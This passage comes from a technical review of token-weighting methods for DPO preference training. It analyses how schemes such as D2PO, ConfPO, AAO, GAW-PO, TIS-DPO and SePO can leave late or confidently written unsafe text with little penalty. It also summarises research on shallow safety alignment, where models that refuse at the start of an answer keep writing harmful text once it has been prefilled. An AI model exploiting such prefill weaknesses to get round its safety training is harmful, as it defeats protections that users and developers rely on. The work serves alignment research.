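with $\mu = (T-1)/2$ and $s = T/4$. The curve $P_t$, which they call a Gaussian prior, peaks in the middle of the answer and drops to about 0.14 of its peak at both ends. So it lowers the opening just as much as the ending. The last tenth of the answer gets 3.4% of the curve's total weight, and so does the first tenth. Yang, Lin and colleagues chose this shape because language models tend to give too much importance to the beginning and end of a text and too little to the middle.

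The other component, $I_t$, measures how strongly a token affects the model's most confident prediction at the final position. These scores add up to 1 over the answer. If the curve's values also add up to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, a final token with a score of zero still gets about 11% of the average weight, far more than a token gets at the end of a long answer under D2PO.

The content score can also outweigh the position curve, so that a token at the end of an answer keeps a high weight. In one of the paper's examples, a bad answer about a headache tells the user to just take some painkillers casually and ends by saying it should be fine. The last word, "fine", has a weight of 0.97 and "painkillers" has 0.91, although "take" has only 0.03. The answer is only about a dozen words long, so it is a weak test of how the method treats trailing text.

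The method's reliability score on Llama 3.2 3B was 86.8 with the curve, 82.5 without it, and 80.0 with equal weights for all tokens. As with D2PO, no experiment tested for harmful output.

D2PO gives the opening more weight than the middle and TI-DPO gives it less, yet both score higher than plain DPO, so it is hard to tell from such benchmarks which positions matter. Huang and colleagues criticize position rules as not robust and use the content of the answers instead. The important tokens also change during training, which a fixed schedule doesn't account for. *Se-DPO* (2026) found only a 56% overlap between the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in DPO training and those with the largest log-ratios late in training.

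### Does blocking the opening block the rest?

The best argument for decay is that a model writes from left to right, so it must write the beginning of a bad answer before it can reach the end. If the model gives the opening with probability $p$, and the harmful ending after that opening with probability $h$, it gives the whole answer with probability $p \times h$. Cutting $p$ to a hundredth of its value cuts the product to a hundredth too, even if training doesn't change $h$, so on this view weight on late tokens is wasted.

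Good evidence supports the argument for requests that a model should refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B that had no safety training. The models produced harmful answers 68.6% and 85.4% of the time. When their answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%, because the models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal.

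Something similar seems to hold for general quality. In another experiment by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, a DPO-trained model wrote the first part of each answer and the reference model wrote the rest. At the same distance from the reference model, these answers earned more reward than answers written entirely by a blend of the two models.

The argument fails for the Python script. Its two answers open with nearly the same code, so training can't block the bad answer's opening without also blocking the good one's. If the first 200 tokens are identical, the pushes on them cancel under D2PO, as they do under plain DPO. That leaves only the comment itself to correct, and the weights there start at 0.018.

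Even when blocking the opening works, $h$ stays as high as before. This matters whenever the model reaches the same point another way, for instance after an opening that the training pairs didn't include.

Safety training has tended to leave $h$ unchanged. In 2024 Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful answers with those of the versions without safety training. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They called this shallow alignment and gave two reasons. People who write example answers almost never start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely writes a harmful continuation, so there is little to penalize.

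The problem persists in newer models. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) and *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) both found that models that reliably refuse at the start of an answer often continue harmful text once the answer contains some. Lyu and colleagues found this even after a long safe opening. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings, and doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

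### Small gradients at equal weights

Plain DPO can have less effect on late tokens even though its loss weights every token's log-probability equally, because a given change in the model's parameters moves some log-probabilities far more than others.

At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, a small rise in its logit raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times as much. That factor is 0.7 for a token with probability 0.3 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9, so a small change in a near-certain token's logit barely changes its log-probability. Late tokens tend to be more certain because the preceding text narrows what can follow.

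Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume "autoregressive consistency", meaning that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token of a training answer a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The gradient of the model's predictions at those late positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters can move the logits. The gradient of the DPO loss therefore comes mainly from the tokens up to $t_c$. One training step hardly changes the late predictions, so they are still near-certain at the next step and their gradients stay small. The proof requires a smaller step size for a larger number of steps, so it covers only a limited total amount of training.

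Decay multiplies this disadvantage. If an opening token has a probability of 0.3 and a token at position 200 has a probability of 0.9, plain DPO pushes the opening token's logit about 7 times as strongly as the late token's, while D2PO pushes it about 400 times as strongly. Shao and colleagues saw that DPO changes early tokens most and took this as a reason to weight them more. Lyu and colleagues attribute the same pattern to predictable text and consider it a cause of fragile safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly treats the uneven effect of safety training across positions as incomplete learning.

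However, the theorem describes an idealized model. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B give to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rise sharply after the first few positions but settle around 0.5. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the factor $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ equals 1, so the bound gives no reduction. The exact factor $1-p$ is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5. In real models, late gradients are therefore probably smaller than early ones on average but well above zero, and Lyu and colleagues present the measurements as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

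The analysis covers only late text that follows predictably from what precedes it, such as the tenth sentence of a refusal or of a harmful set of instructions. The unsafe Python comment departs abruptly from the code before it. After 200 tokens of clean code, the words that begin the bad advice might have a probability of only 0.05. The factor $1-p$ is then 0.95, so plain DPO corrects those words about as strongly as it would an unlikely opening.

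Decay therefore matters more when a good answer turns harmful near the end than when an answer is harmful throughout. In a answer that is harmful throughout, the late correction is small even under plain DPO, and a block on the opening makes up for much of what decay removes. When a good answer turns harmful late, plain DPO would make a substantial correction at the turn. D2PO divides that correction by 57 at token 200, and a block on the opening cannot replace it.

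### Teaching a model to stop midway

The known remedies for shallow alignment put training signal late in the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This helps, but the protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. Lyu and colleagues trained models to return to a refusal after harmful text at random positions in the answer, and these models recovered much more reliably from harm that appeared partway through.

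In training examples of this sort, the decisive token is the first word of the refusal, which comes late by design. If developers put these examples into preference pairs and train with D2PO, a refusal that begins at token 200 starts with a weight of 0.018, so the decay would remove most of the training signal from the refusal.

Models seem to have the information they would need to stop. Zhang and colleagues took harmful and harmless answers, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through, and read the model's internal state at that marker. A simple linear classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart with more than 99.5% accuracy in models from several families. Classification was much less accurate from the state at the last ordinary token of the answer. If the information is already there, late training may only have to connect it to the model's behaviour,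 which should take less correction than teaching the distinction from scratch. This is a conjecture, and it is unknown how little correction would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues use the classifier as a check while the model writes, and it stopped nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. This kind of check works regardless of the token weights used in training. But the classifier was trained on openly harmful conversations, and the tests don't include subtler cases, such as a bad security tip in an otherwise helpful script.

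Newer designs also move the important tokens away from the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it decides how to respond. The changes from training are spread over the assessment, peak near the decision and fade after it. If the assessment takes 100 tokens, D2PO would give the decision a weight of 0.13. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, the weight at the start of its answer would be about two billionths, and the whole answer would count as trailing text.

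## Weights from confidence or overlap, and repeated boilerplate

A position rule gives an unsafe tip and a harmless sign-off the same weight if they come at the same point in an answer. Other estimators base the weights on the text itself, still without a separate scoring model. Some use the probability that the model in training gives each token, and others compare the two answers in the pair. Either method can give a low weight to boilerplate, the stock wording that a model repeats across answers, because it is easy to predict and tends to appear in both answers.

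### Training on the less predictable tokens

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, train only on tokens whose probability is at or below the average for their response:

$$w_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_t \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Most tokens are easy to predict, and the very unlikely ones pull the average down, so fewer than half fall below it. Training used about 40% of tokens at first, and by the end it used 45% for Mistral 7B and 49% for Llama 3 8B.

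ConfPO is based on the idea that an unexpected word carries more information than a predictable one. In one example, the task is to put five numbers in descending order and give the first number in the new list. The rejected answer starts with 22 instead of 99 and then gives 1 as the first number. ConfPO penalizes the wrong "1" because it has a low probability, but skips the second digit of "22" because it follows predictably from the first.

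The main version of ConfPO builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Yoon and colleagues compared it with training on all tokens and with training on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Tokens used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
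| None (before preference training) | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| All (SimPO) | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Random selection | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Below-average probability (ConfPO) | 28.9% | 28.3% |

Random selection does worse than using every token, so the choice of tokens matters. Training on only the above-average tokens produced no improvement or made the model worse, while training on only the below-average tokens beat training on all of them. The gain over SimPO is only 1.3 to 1.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation that Yoon and colleagues report for the uncorrected win rates. With DPO, the same mask raised the score from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama, but the plain DPO models came from an earlier project, so their training may not match exactly.

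The selected tokens are spread evenly over the length of the answers, so ConfPO doesn't underweight endings the way D2PO does. ConfPO's tests cover general requests and technical questions, but not safety.

### Harmful text the model already writes confidently

Suppose the tokens of the rejected Python script have an average probability of 0.6. The unsafe comment interrupts the code, so its first word probably has a low probability and gets the full penalty. But after "if the upload fails, set verify=", the word "False" might have a probability of 0.95, which is above the average, so ConfPO doesn't penalize it. Training therefore makes the comment less likely to start, without directly making "False" less likely once the comment is underway.

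The problem gets worse the more reliably a model writes the harmful passage. A model that ends most of its scripts with this advice gives even the first word of the comment a high probability, so ConfPO may skip the entire comment.

However, plain DPO already gives confident tokens small gradients, because the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Masking these tokens therefore removes only small gradients.

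Weak pushes can still add up. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and each training step moves their logits by a small constant $c$ times the gradient. Let $u$ be the harmful token's logit minus the other token's, so that $p = \sigma(u)$. Each step lowers $u$ by $2c(1-p)$, and the number of steps needed to get from $u_0$ down to $u_1$ is approximately

$$\frac{(u_0 + e^{u_0}) - (u_1 + e^{u_1})}{2c}$$

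Lowering the harmful token's probability from 0.95 to 0.5 takes about $21/(2c)$ steps, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 takes only about $4/(2c)$. ConfPO blocks the slow first stage, so the faster second stage never begins unless something else lowers the probability first.

How much this matters depends on whether plain DPO would have trained long enough to change the probabilities of confident tokens much. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as easier tokens raise the margin, so training may well end before a confident token's probability has changed much, in which case ConfPO removes very little of what plain DPO would have learned. But the models that Yoon and colleagues trained on only the confident tokens eventually learned to rank most training pairs correctly by those tokens. The gradients on these tokens were evidently large enough to change their probabilities when there were no easier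 tokens to lower the loss.

ConfPO also recomputes its selection of tokens as the model changes. If the average probability is 0.6, a harmful token in a rejected response with a probability of 0.65 gets no penalty. If penalties on related text lower it to 0.55, ConfPO selects it and training lowers it further. But a harmful token that starts at 0.55 can rise above the average through changes elsewhere in the model, and it then loses its penalty just as it becomes more likely. Recomputing the selection therefore helps most when training is already making the harmful token less likely. In a chosen response, it also helps by stopping ConfPO from promoting an overlooked harmful token once the token's probability passes the average.

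Errors do sometimes become more confident during training. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program checks the model's answers. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a substantial fraction of its wrong answers became much more probable than they had been under the reference model. They concluded that such errors need a larger penalty, not a smaller one, and multiplied the penalty on each wrong answer by

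$$1 + \alpha\log(1 + e^{c})$$

where $c$ is the log-ratio between the current model and the reference model, averaged over the answer's tokens in practice, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The multiplier is $1 + 2.13\alpha$ for an answer with $c = 2$ and $1 + 0.05\alpha$ for one with $c = -3$. This improved results on two mathematics benchmarks with all three models tested.

The method of Xu and colleagues works on whole answers and measures confidence by how much more probable the text has become than it was under the reference model, whereas ConfPO skips text that is probable in absolute terms. A harmful habit that the model already had before preference training would have $c$ near 0, so it would get only a slightly larger penalty than usual.

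### High-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter mask in reinforcement learning, based on entropy rather than on the probability of the token that appears. The entropy at position $t$ is $H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$, summed over every token $j$ that could come next. It is close to 0 when one continuation has nearly all the probability, and larger when several are plausible. In each batch, the model is updated only on the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 45.6% when trained on all tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 42.9% rather than 38.1%, and the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. Words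 such as "however" and "suppose" tend to have high entropy, while word endings, fragments of source code and parts of formulas tend to have low entropy.

An entropy mask can miss harmful text that ConfPO would catch. Suppose that after some clean code the model gives the next line of code a probability of 98%, with the remaining 2% spread over many alternatives, including an unsafe comment. The entropy is then between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the cutoff of 0.67 that Wang, Yu and colleagues measured in a sample of reasoning text. If the model writes the comment, the mask skips its first token, which ConfPO would select because it was very improbable. Entropy is recomputed during training, but this changes little, since more than 86% of the high-entropy positions were the same before and after training. The tests cover only mathematics and code.

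Skipping tokens doesn't have to change what a model learns on average. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) cuts each training answer at a random point and updates the model only on the part before the cut. It divides each remaining token's contribution by the probability that the cut leaves it in, which is importance weighting in the statistical sense. A token with a one-in-four chance of remaining gets a weight of 4 when it does, so its average weight is 1. No token permanently loses its correction, but the updates are noisier.

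### Text that both answers share

Researchers who compare the two answers disagree about whether shared text should count less or more. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, give it less weight. Their method, AAO, starts from each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the model has taken any context into account. It compares this vector with the embedding of every token in the other answer and records the highest similarity $S$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is then

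$$w = \begin{cases}(1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > a\\ 1 & \text{if } b \le S \le a\\ 1+S & \text{if } S < b\end{cases}$$

A small network learns the thresholds $a$ and $b$ during training. An exact match has $S = 1$ and therefore a weight of zero, so AAO masks any token that also appears somewhere in the other answer. (The printed formula for $S$ scales each token's similarities separately, which would give every token a score of 1 and mask both answers completely. The accompanying text describes scaling over all pairs of tokens, which is presumably what the method does.)

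This can hide harm that appears only in the rejected answer. Suppose the chosen Python script contains the settings `verify=True` and `debug=False`, and a comment in the rejected script recommends `verify=False`. The tokens "verify", "=" and "False" have exact matches in the chosen script, so they get no penalty, even though the chosen script never recommends switching off the check. Dutulescu and colleagues also criticize AAO for treating a token as shared without considering its context.

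The damage is smaller when the answers differ by a single word. If the chosen answer says "You should not mix bleach with ammonia" and the rejected one leaves out "not", every token in the rejected sentence has a match and gets a weight of zero. But training still raises the probability of "not" after "You should", which leaves less probability for "mix". Once the comment in the Python script has started, training doesn't lower the probability of the remaining comment tokens in this way, because the chosen script has no comment there.

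Li, Yin and colleagues also tested AAO for safety. They trained models on helpful and harmless dialogue, gave them harmful requests from two standard collections, and had a safety classifier judge the answers. With a Llama 3.1 8B base model, 83.1% of answers were harmless after DPO, 83.4% with random weights and 91.3% with AAO. For Mistral 7B, AAO raised the share from 95.5% to 97.4%. Lowering the weight of shared tokens didn't make these models less safe overall, but the improvement may not come from the weights alone, since AAO also adds a loss term that makes chosen responses more probable. The requests were also openly harmful, so the test gives little information about a single unsafe sentence in an otherwise helpful answer.

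Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, do the opposite with their method, OTPO. They argue that when two answers agree on something, it is probably the part that answers the question. OTPO treats the tokens of each answer as a supply of weight and finds the cheapest way to move the weight from one answer to the other. Moving it between two tokens costs little if the model represents them similarly in context. If $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved between chosen token $i$ and rejected token $j$, the token weights are

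$$w_i^+ = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}, \qquad w_j^- = \sum_i \Gamma_{ij}$$

OTPO then rescales the weights so that each answer's weights add up to the length of the shorter answer. In an example about the capital of France, the shared statement that it is Paris gets weights above 1.5, while a remark about Victor Hugo's birthplace, found only in the rejected answer, gets weights below 0.7.

The unsafe comment in the Python script appears only in the rejected answer and resembles little in the chosen one, so OTPO lowers its weight and raises the weight of the shared code, which is the reverse of what this example needs. At a weight of 0.7, the comment would still get 70% of the penalty it gets under plain DPO.

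Most of OTPO's benefit comes from balancing long answers against short ones, not from favouring shared text. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 48.1% with DPO and 53.4% with OTPO. Giving all tokens within an answer the same weight, while keeping the totals for the two answers equal, raised the DPO result to 52.6%. Li, Huzhang and colleagues note that their models may still produce harmful output, which the study didn't fully address.

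### Comparing gradients in GAW-PO

GAW-PO compares the effects of tokens on the model rather than the tokens themselves. Dutulescu and colleagues calculate the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and take its dot product with a gradient direction for the whole chosen response. They take a second dot product with the average of these directions over all the chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that penalizing the token would probably make chosen text less probable too, so GAW-PO gives the token a lower weight:

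$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{i}|s_i|}\right)$$

The maximum runs over all tokens in the same rejected response, so the fraction always lies between $-1$ and $1$. The weights therefore lie between

$$\sigma(-1) = \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.27 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(1) = \frac{e}{1+e} \approx 0.73$$

A rejected token with a score of 0 gets a weight of 0.5. The highest possible weight is $e$ (about 2.7) times the lowest. Every rejected token keeps some, but not all, of its DPO penalty. Chosen tokens always have a weight of 1.

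Three worked examples show where the weights fall. In the first, the prompt asks for the drug combinations in a sentence about cancer treatment, as a JSON array with no other text. The rejected answer breaks this format by wrapping the array in code markers, and it invents a combination of "ASS1", a gene, with "siRNA", a laboratory technique. The penalty falls mainly on the tokens where each error begins. The opening code marker gets a high weight and the closing one a lower weight. "ASS" gets a high weight, while the tokens that complete "ASS1" and "siRNA" get low weights.

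Low weights make sense for the end of a word, which is harmless without the beginning, but they are riskier for instructions. In the unsafe Python comment, the words that depart from the chosen script might get a weight near 0.73, while "verify=False" at the end might get 0.27 as a natural continuation. Training would then mainly discourage the model from starting the comment. If the model starts it anyway, perhaps because the user asks about failed uploads, the dangerous part will have received only about a quarter of the usual correction. ConfPO could give it none.

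GAW-PO does take context into account. In a chemistry example, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. The code marker gets a high weight in the drug example but a low one in an answer to a prompt that doesn't forbid it. AAO's embeddings can't capture these distinctions because they are the same in every context.

At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% over the 11 benchmarks, against 41.0% for DPO and 40.5% for AAO, although Dutulescu and colleagues used fixed thresholds for AAO instead of learned ones. They compute the GAW-PO weights once, before training, so the weights don't adapt if the model later becomes more confident in a harmful token. If the model is already confident in a token at the start, the token's gradient is small, so its score is usually near 0 and its weight about 0.5.

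### An unsafe disclaimer in both answers

Suppose a user asks how to treat a headache, and both answers contain the same disclaimer: "This medicine is safe at any dose, so there is no need to ask a pharmacist." The annotator prefers one answer because its explanation is clearer. How much of the failure to correct the disclaimer is due to the weighting?

If the same disclaimer opens both answers, it gets no net training signal, at least under methods that weight both copies equally. Its context is identical in both answers, so the upward push on the preferred copy and the downward push on the rejected copy cancel, even under plain DPO. AAO masks both copies, which has the same result.

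GAW-PO lowers weights only in the rejected response, so the upward push on the chosen copy of the disclaimer and the downward push on the rejected copy don't cancel, and the weighting itself trains the model to repeat the disclaimer. The same tokens in the same context have the same gradients, so the rejected copy tends to align with the chosen response and is quite likely to get a low weight. At the lowest weight, the net upward push is 0.73 times the push on a full-weight chosen token.

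If the disclaimer comes at the end, the cancellation is no longer exact, because the answers must differ somewhere before it. Take one token of the disclaimer, and let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between its gradients in the two contexts, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Assume for simplicity that the two gradients have the same length. A small training step then changes the token's log-probability in proportion to

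$$w^+ - \rho w^- \ \text{ after the chosen text}, \qquad \rho w^+ - w^- \ \text{ after the rejected text}$$

The table shows the results for $\rho = 0.9$, assuming that OTPO gives both copies a weight of 1.5 and that GAW-PO gives the rejected copy its lowest weight.

| Method | After the chosen text | After the rejected text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| AAO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
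| OTPO | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| GAW-PO | +0.76 | +0.63 | +0.69 |

Plain DPO makes the disclaimer slightly more likely after text like the better answer and slightly less likely after text like the worse one. If the two contexts are very different, $\rho$ is lower and both changes are larger, but in both cases they average out to zero. Li, Yin and colleagues describe these opposing changes as a source of confusion that limits DPO, and AAO removes them. But the changes can also carry useful information, since the same word can be right in one context and wrong in another, like "acid" in the chemistry example.

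To correct the disclaimer, training needs pairs in which only the rejected answer contains it. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs are like this and the other 90 have the disclaimer in both answers. The next table adds up the pushes on one token of the disclaimer. One unit is the push on a full-weight token at a given margin, and the contexts are similar enough to treat $\rho$ as 1. The ConfPO figures are for a model that already writes the disclaimer confidently.

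| Method | 90 pairs with the disclaimer in both answers | 10 pairs with it only in the rejected answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| ConfPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AAO | 0 | 0 to about −10 | 0 to about −10 |
| OTPO, weight 0.7 when unmatched | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| GAW-PO, weight 0.27 | +66 | −3 | +63 |

Plain DPO learns from the 10 informative pairs, though slowly if the model produces the disclaimer habitually. ConfPO learns nothing from them while the model's confidence in the disclaimer's tokens stays above the average. AAO's result depends on whether the chosen answer uses the same words elsewhere, and a sensible answer about headaches may well mention doses and pharmacists. OTPO keeps most of the correction.

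The result for GAW-PO is an extreme case. A disclaimer that the model already writes confidently would get a weight closer to 0.5, which would change the total to +40, and its small gradients would make each push weak. The direction would still be wrong, and widespread boilerplate could make the problem worse. If most chosen responses in a dataset contain the disclaimer, the average chosen direction supports it too, so GAW-PO can give it a low weight even in the 10 pairs where the chosen answer leaves it out. In the experiments by Dutulescu and colleagues, the dataset average determined the score for about 21% of rejected tokens, and the paired response determined the rest. Giving matching text in matching contexts the same weight in both answers would restore the cancellation and keep the lower penalties elsewhere.

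## Weights scored by a model, and code comments

Unsafe advice can come early or late and be worded predictably or surprisingly, so rules based on position, confidence or overlap catch it only by chance. A model that has learned which text people prefer might recognize the advice itself. Several methods use such a model as the weight estimator, and some of them make the trained model much safer in tests. Harmful text can still go unpenalized if the estimator has learned something wrong about it or, in some methods, if it has learned nothing about it.

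### How TIS-DPO calculates a weight

In the most successful version of TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues get the two models with opposite preferences by training one copy with DPO on the preference data as it stands and a second copy on the same data with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be the probabilities that these two models give to a token after the text before it. The token's estimated reward is the logarithm of their ratio:

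$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi^+_t}{\pi^-_t}$$

A positive $r_t$ means that the token fits the better answers more than the worse ones. Liu and colleagues then clamp the estimate, replacing anything below $-0.5$ with $-0.5$ and anything above 1.5 with 1.5. The weight is an exponential of the result, with the sign reversed for rejected responses:

$$w_t^+ = e^{\text{clamp}(r_t)}, \qquad w_t^- = e^{-\text{clamp}(r_t)}$$

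The weights therefore range from $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ to $e^{1.5} = 4.48$ in chosen responses, and from $e^{-1.5} = 0.22$ to $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ in rejected responses. The weight of 0.22 in earlier examples is the minimum for rejected responses.

| $\pi^+_t / \pi^-_t$ | Weight in a chosen response | Weight in a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.48 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
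| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 1.65 |

When the two models assign a token the same probability, its weight is 1, as in plain DPO. So if neither model has learned anything about a kind of harm, TIS-DPO penalizes that harm about as much as plain DPO would. A rejected token gets the lowest weight only if the positive model gives it at least 4.5 times the probability that the negative model does.

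Training the two models with ordinary DPO also gives some protection. If the data contains enough pairs for plain DPO to learn that the unsafe Python comment is bad, the positive model gives the comment a lower probability than the negative model does, and the comment's weight rises above 1. With too few such pairs, the weight stays near 1. The comment loses much of its penalty only if the positive model gives its words a higher probability for some other reason, such as similar words being common in good answers.

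Liu and colleagues also tried two ways to get the contrasting models with less compute. The first trains one copy to imitate the chosen responses and another to imitate the rejected ones. The second needs no training and prompts the same model to act as a harmless assistant or a harmful one.

### Safety results and the random-weight test

Liu and colleagues measured safety by giving the trained models harmful requests from two standard collections and using Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to classify the answers. The table shows the share of answers classified as safe. PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH are the preference datasets used for training.

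| Method | Llama 2 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B, Anthropic-HH | Mistral 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% |
| TIS-DPO, prompted models | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% |
| TIS-DPO, imitation-trained models | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% |

The gains depend heavily on the quality of the estimator. With prompted models, TIS-DPO is no better than DPO overall. The best version uses about three times as much computation as DPO, but this explains little of the difference, since DPO reached only 79.8% after three passes through the data.

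Setting every weight to 1 gave 74.9% on Llama 2 7B, almost the same as DPO. This comparison does not rule out that TIS-DPO may also work by shifting the balance between chosen and rejected responses, since the estimated weights can be much larger in the chosen ones. The overall size of the weights matters little. Halving all of them gave 95.8% and doubling them gave 95.2%.

Random weights gave only 21%, which looks like strong evidence that putting low weights on the wrong tokens is dangerous. But Liu and colleagues describe these weights as random numbers between the two clamping limits, which are $-0.5$ and 1.5. Those limits apply to the estimated reward, before the exponential. If the numbers were used directly as weights and drawn uniformly, a quarter of them were negative:

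$$\frac{0-(-0.5)}{1.5-(-0.5)} = 0.25$$

A negative weight reverses the training signal, making a token in a harmful rejected response more probable and a token in a safe chosen response less probable. Liu and colleagues don't state the distribution, so it is an inference that a quarter of the weights were negative. If they did apply the exponential, every weight was positive. Negative weights are the more likely explanation because the drop was so large. In the AAO experiments, random weights left the share of harmless answers almost unchanged. The 21% may come largely from training in the wrong direction, so it is poor evidence about low weights.

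The tests of the clamping limits are more informative. Widening the limits to $-2$ and 4 lowers the weight floor in rejected responses from 0.22 to 0.018, and the model was still judged safe 95.8% of the time. Limits of $-4$ and 8 lower the floor to about 0.0003, which practically masks the tokens that receive it, and the model was judged safe 91.8% of the time. So a very low floor does little damage on openly harmful requests, presumably because the estimator rarely assigns the floor weight to openly harmful words.

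Liu and colleagues checked the weights by asking GPT-4 to list the words that make a response harmless. On average, these words had higher weights than 88.3% of the tokens in the same response when DPO-trained models set the weights, and 69.1% when prompted models did. This is a useful test of the high weights, but it gives no information about harmful words with low weights, because GPT-4 looked for words that contribute to harmlessness. Liu and colleagues also note that GPT-4's lists tend to omit relevant words.

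In long responses, TIS-DPO's weights tend to rise with position, so it doesn't give endings less weight as D2PO does. Liu and colleagues treated the rise as a bias and tried correcting it with a decay factor of 0.995 per token, which raised the share of safe responses from 96.7% to 97.9%. This correction removes 63% of the weight at token 200, so a code comment there that already had the lowest weight would fall from 0.22 to 0.08.

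### Training on the tokens an oracle selects

SePO, which masks all but 30% of tokens, also gets its scores from a DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues first train a small "oracle" model with DPO, then score each token in the dataset by

$$s_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{oracle},t}}{\pi_{\text{base},t}}$$

where the base model is the oracle before its DPO training. SePO keeps the tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and those with the lowest scores in each rejected response. The loss then averages over the selected tokens, so each of them gets about 3.3 times the push it would get in an average over the whole response.

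SePO works well on general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had a length-corrected win rate of 17.5% with SePO, 13.7% with DPO and 8.4% before training. The oracle can also be much smaller than the model it helps to train. A 410-million-parameter oracle selected tokens for a 6.9-billion-parameter model and still gave better results than DPO.

Training with a poor oracle can make a model worse. When Yang and colleagues trained the oracle on less than 40% of the data, a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored lower than it had before preference training. The thresholds for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were 50% and 70%. Weak oracles tend to give most tokens similar scores, so small errors can determine which tokens are selected.

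Unlike TIS-DPO, SePO usually masks a rejected token if its oracle model has learned nothing about that token. The token's score is near zero, and SePO penalizes it only if the score is in the lowest 30%. An oracle that has learned a little about a rare harm may still not score the harmful token low enough, so SePO can fail to correct a harm that plain DPO would correct weakly.

Harmful content can also escape the penalty when other tokens in the answer compete with it for selection. In a rejected script of 200 tokens, only 60 can be selected, and a long, obviously wrong function may fill all 60 places. An unsafe comment in the same script then gets no penalty, even if the oracle has learned that it is bad. TIS-DPO avoids this competition by scoring each token separately.

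Benchmark results give developers a reason to mask even more of the rejected response. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of rejected tokens used in training from 10% to 90%, the 1.1-billion-parameter model got worse in four of five settings. They conclude that penalizing good tokens in rejected responses does real damage. That is probably true of general quality, but this experiment did not measure harmful output. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH, which contains judgements about harmlessness, but tested it only on general benchmarks.

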